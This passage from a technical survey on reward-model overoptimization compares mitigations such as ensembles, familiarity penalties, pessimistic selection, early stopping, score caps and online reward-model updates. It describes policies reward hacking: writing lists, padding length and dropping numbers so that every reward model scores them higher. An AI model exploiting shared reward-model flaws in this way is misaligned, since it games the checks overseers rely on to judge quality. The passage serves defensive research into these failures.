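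In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules still needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

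This made ensembles more useful when their members differed in pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the base policy 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3 percent, and one whose members differed in pretraining reached 90 percent. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as combining them by more cautious rules.

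Reinforcement learning still found flaws that all members of the ensemble shared. A policy trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case every member gave the changed outputs higher rewards, so measuring disagreement between members did not reveal the flaws.

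A simple formula shows why. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance A and an individual part with variance B. The mean of k models has an error variance of

A + B/k

and the disagreement between the models estimates only B. With A and B both 0.5, five models cut the error variance from 1.0 to 0.6, and no number of models can cut it below 0.5. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a corresponding result for KL-regularized policies. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the gold reward would produce if the models' errors are unbiased, but a bias they share remains.

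Extrapolation produces this kind of shared error. In the earlier length example, five linear models trained on the same ratings would all assign a score of 4.8 to a response that is 5 standard deviations longer than average and has a true quality of 0. Even if each model had its own set of 13,500 ratings, their scores would differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

Training each ensemble member on different data makes their errors less alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses separate subsets and takes the lowest implied reward. But smaller subsets make each member less accurate, which is why the 2023 experiments trained every model on all the data.

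Regression-trained models are easier to combine than pairwise ones. Pairwise scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the lowest or median score across models may reflect only differences in those constants. Eisenstein and colleagues had to correct for this by adding a term to the pairwise loss that pulls scores towards zero, but models trained on ratings don't need this correction.

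Ensembles multiply the computation needed to score a response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to use estimates that need less computation. One option is to calculate the uncertainty in the output head's weights. This uncertainty has an exact formula for squared error with a ridge penalty, if rating errors and the prior on the weights follow normal distributions. With both variances equal to 1, a trait seen in 25 training responses adds a standard error of 0.2, while a trait never seen adds 1.0. The optimizer can therefore avoid traits that are missing from the training data, but only if the features represent them. The formula also assumes that quality is linear in the features, so it would miss the error in the length example, as the ensemble does.

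### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach penalizes unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base policy. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, and the optimizer subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward score. This addresses extrapolation more directly than an ensemble does, and it needs prompts but no new ratings.

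They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OpenAssistant reward model, after training the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
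| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

At 512 draws on GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points. Stopping at the best number of draws would have recovered 7.8 of those points without any penalty. On the two harder tasks, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. This is stronger evidence that this reward model is weak than it is evidence about how large a penalty should be.

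Some of the gain from the familiarity penalty may come from formatting. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Typical answers follow the format, so the penalty favours answers that a grader can read. Open-ended writing is harder because an original answer and an exploit can look equally unfamiliar.

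Larger networks reproduced the features with about half the error but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses.

### Pessimistic selection with a guarantee

Huang and colleagues limit how much more likely any response can become. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In that policy,

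new probability of y = base probability of y × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows in proportion to the score, whereas in the ideal KL-regularized policy it grows exponentially. The method works in two steps:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ that makes the average factor equal to 1.
2. Go through a set of responses and accept each with a probability equal to its factor divided by the largest factor that the reward scale allows. Return the first one accepted, or one further draw if none is.

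Drawing more responses makes this approximation more accurate but does not strengthen the optimization, which depends on β. The table applies the method to the earlier example, in which 1 in 10,000 responses is flawed and scores 10 despite a true quality of 0.

| Method | Share of flawed responses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.084 | 1% | 1.9 |

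Pessimistic selection takes about 107 draws on average to accept a response, roughly as many as best-of-100, and here it returns worse responses. But a developer with a budget of 10,000 draws can use it without risking the collapse in the second row.

A well-chosen β limits regret to the order of √(C·ε²), where C is the coverage number and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. This matches the earlier lower bound up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, at C = 100 and ε² = 0.0001 the bound is 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.34 for best-of-n. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows, so β needs tuning just as n does.

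Best-of-n with a well-chosen n can match this rate under the stricter condition that no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base policy. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two conditions are the same for the best policy, so pessimism should improve little on best-of-n with a well-tuned n.

The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy over the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, for two of the four reward models tested, including ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings.

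| Task | Reward model | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenAssistant | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | ArmoRM | +21.1 | +16.2 |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +26.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimistic selection clearly helped with the weak OpenAssistant model on GSM8K. With ArmoRM, the differences are about as large as the margins of error. The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192.

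Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it holds back every unusual response equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. However, their main results don't include this method, and neither study's main results include an ensemble, so we can't use the published figures to rank these methods at the same amount of optimization.

### Stopping the search early

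A developer can also keep the scores as they are and search less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, which uses responses with both proxy and gold scores to find the n in best-of-n that gives the highest gold reward. For the randomized version of best-of-n, it tunes the temperature instead.

They support the search with a theorem that gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, and in that form it is false. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.001 percent, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward is then 0.09 for a single response, 0.71 for best-of-25, 0.01 for best-of-1,000 and almost 1 for best-of-1,000,000. The theorem does hold if average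 gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy score rises, which a developer can check.

For a KL-penalized policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to predict the gold reward at each β before any training. The developer rates a sample of base-policy responses and averages the ratings, weighting each by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for that response. This works only for mild optimization. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.5, a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base policy, 1,000 rated responses give an estimate about as precise as 18 equally weighted ones would. At β = 0.31, which matches best-of-1,000, a few responses determine the result.

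The prediction also describes the ideal policy, which training may not reach. In their tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A β chosen this way may therefore be wrong for an actual training run.

Early stopping guards against every kind of error that the gold ratings reveal, whether it comes from noise, missing information or extrapolation, but only on average across prompts. If a reward model is reliable on half of the prompts and easy to exploit on the rest, a single n will be too small for the first half and too large for the second.

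### Capping the scores

Capping reward scores protects a KL-penalized policy with little loss of quality when flawed responses get impossibly high scores. In the example where flawed responses score 10, the ideal policy at β = 1 returns them 57 percent of the time and has an average quality of 0.43. Capping all scores at 3 cuts that rate to 0.1 percent and raises average quality to 0.98, compared with 1.00 if the scores had no errors. A stronger optimizer would lose more quality to the cap, because it gains more from score differences above it.

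The rating scale gives regression-trained models a natural cap on scores. If ratings go from 0 to 4, no average rating can exceed 4, so any higher score is an error. Pairwise scores have no such limit, so a developer has to choose one from the data. In both cases, a cap does not correct inflated scores below it, such as a 3.5 for a program worth 1.

### Choosing with one model and evaluating with another

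If a second reward model scores the behaviour the optimizer chose, and its errors are independent of the first model's, the optimizer's curse no longer affects the estimate of that behaviour's reward. The choice itself does not improve, and it gets worse if the developer has to split the data to train the second model.

Suppose 1,000 responses each have two ratings. True quality has a variance of 1, and each rating's error has a variance of 2. If we choose the response with the highest average rating, its true quality is 2.29 but its average rating is 4.58. If we choose by the first rating and evaluate with the second, the estimate is accurate, but the chosen response's true quality is only 1.87. Shrinking the average of both ratings gives the better response and an accurate estimate, provided the variances are known.

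Reward models are hard to make independent of one another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining as the selecting model overrated its choices compared with models pretrained separately. Overoptimization in reinforcement learning also appeared smaller when measured with a larger evaluator trained on the same preference data than with a language model that had never seen those data. An evaluator with similar training can therefore understate the decline in quality.

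### Updating the reward model during training

All these methods keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every training step. R2M gives the reward model an additional input, the policy's final hidden states, which are its internal representation of the response. It retrains only the output head and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps the extra computation low. The updates are meant to correct errors that arise when the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data.

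R2M updates the reward model without collecting new ratings. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, then applies the pairwise loss. If the model overrates a response enough to rank it first, the update pushes that response's score even further above the loser's.

The results are nevertheless good. With GRPO and a Llama-3-8B policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5 to 35.6 percent. With a smaller policy, it raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.2 to 81.0 percent. In a related test with RLOO, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent.

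Most of the benefit seems to come from the hidden states. Updating only the output head, using the reward model's own labels, gave 32.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the summary result to 67.0 percent. The policy moved further from its starting point under R2M than under ordinary training, so R2M did not make it more conservative. The main results are final win rates, so they do not show whether quality peaked earlier in training. A developer would still need new human ratings of the policy's current responses to correct a preference that the reward model and the policy share.
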